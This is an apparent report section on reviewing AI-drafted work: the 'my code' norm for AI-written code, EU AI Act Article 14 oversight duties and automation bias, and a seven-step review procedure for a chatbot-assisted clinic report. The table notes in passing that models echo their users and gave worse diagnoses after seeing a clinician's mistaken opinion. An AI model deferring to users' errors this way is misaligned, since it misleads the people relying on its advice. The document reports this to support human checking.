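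The penalty for disclosure probably varies between workplaces. Ye interviewed Chinese journalists about what they expected colleagues to think. The experiment at Microsoft, where almost every participant used AI for coding, found no detectable penalty for code or its author. The council could make honesty less risky by routinely asking everyone which passages a chatbot drafted and keeping the answers out of performance reviews.

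### "My code" and Article 14

Many developers hold whoever submits AI-written code accountable for it. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News and found wide support for the norm "It's not AI's code, it's my code". Some organisations have made it official policy. Developers also proposed limiting submissions to 500 lines, reviewing one's own code before asking others to, and having a second team review it. These proposals come from online discussions, with no measurements of whether they work. The posts were found by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so they came mostly from people who were already annoyed.

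The norm of calling the code you submit "my code" is useful as a rule about responsibility. One reviewer in the study asked submitters whether they knew what their code did, and rejected it when they didn't. But often the submitter didn't write the code, and a programmer who starts to believe she did may check it less strictly than she would check a machine's. It would be safer for her to say that the AI wrote the code and that she is responsible for it.

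Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) also requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

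For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I will apply from 2 August 2028.

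Article 14 addresses misattribution only indirectly. The clause on automation bias covers people who overrate output they know came from a system. Nothing in the article covers an overseer who mistakes the system's text for her own. The duty to enable correct interpretation might cover an overseer who mistakes her own opinion, repeated by the system, for independent advice, but the article doesn't mention this case. An ordinary report on clinic staffing would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

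### A review procedure for the clinic report

The analyst's report contains 100 claims, 70 of them from the chatbot. The council could combine the remedies as follows.

| Step | Evidence that it improves error finding |
|---|---|
| 1. Before opening the chatbot, the analyst writes down her own explanation for the vacancies and keeps it out of the chat. | Direct but mixed. Radiologists who answered first seemed to resist wrong advice slightly better, but also resisted right advice. Models gave worse diagnoses when they saw a clinician's mistaken opinion. |
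| 2. After drafting, she searches the transcript and marks who first supplied each claim. | Indirect. People forget sources, but nobody has tested whether such marks help them find errors. |
| 3. She asks a new chat session to explain the vacancies, without mentioning rents. | Indirect. Models echo their users, but a neutral session can still share her mistakes. |
| 4. A colleague who took no part checks the chatbot's 70 claims and ten of the analyst's, chosen at random, against original sources. The copy doesn't show who wrote what. | Indirect. Readers judged reasoning better with no author named than with a human named. |
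| 5. Before each check, the colleague notes what she would see if the claim were wrong. | None. Failed checks in the coding experiment suggest that it could help. |
| 6. The analyst plants ten errors in the colleague's copy, tells her afterwards which ones she missed, and removes them all. | Indirect. Programmers found more defects after feedback, but they had also had practice. |
| 7. The analyst signs a statement of what the chatbot drafted, who checked which claims, and which judgements she can defend herself. | None. It records responsibility. |

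The 80 claims in step 4 should contain about 7.3 of the 7.9 errors expected in the report. Checking the ten claims from the analyst's own part will probably turn up few mistakes, but it tests the assumption that she makes fewer than the chatbot. If the colleague finds two or three errors in those ten, the colleague should also check the analyst's other 20 claims.

The full procedure would be too much for a routine memo. If the council has time for only 30 checks, the analyst should still do step 2 and have her colleague check 30 of the chatbot's claims. They would catch about 3 errors, no more than the analyst who had 40 false memories did. But they would know that 40 of the chatbot's claims were still unchecked, and could tell the director before anyone relied on the report.
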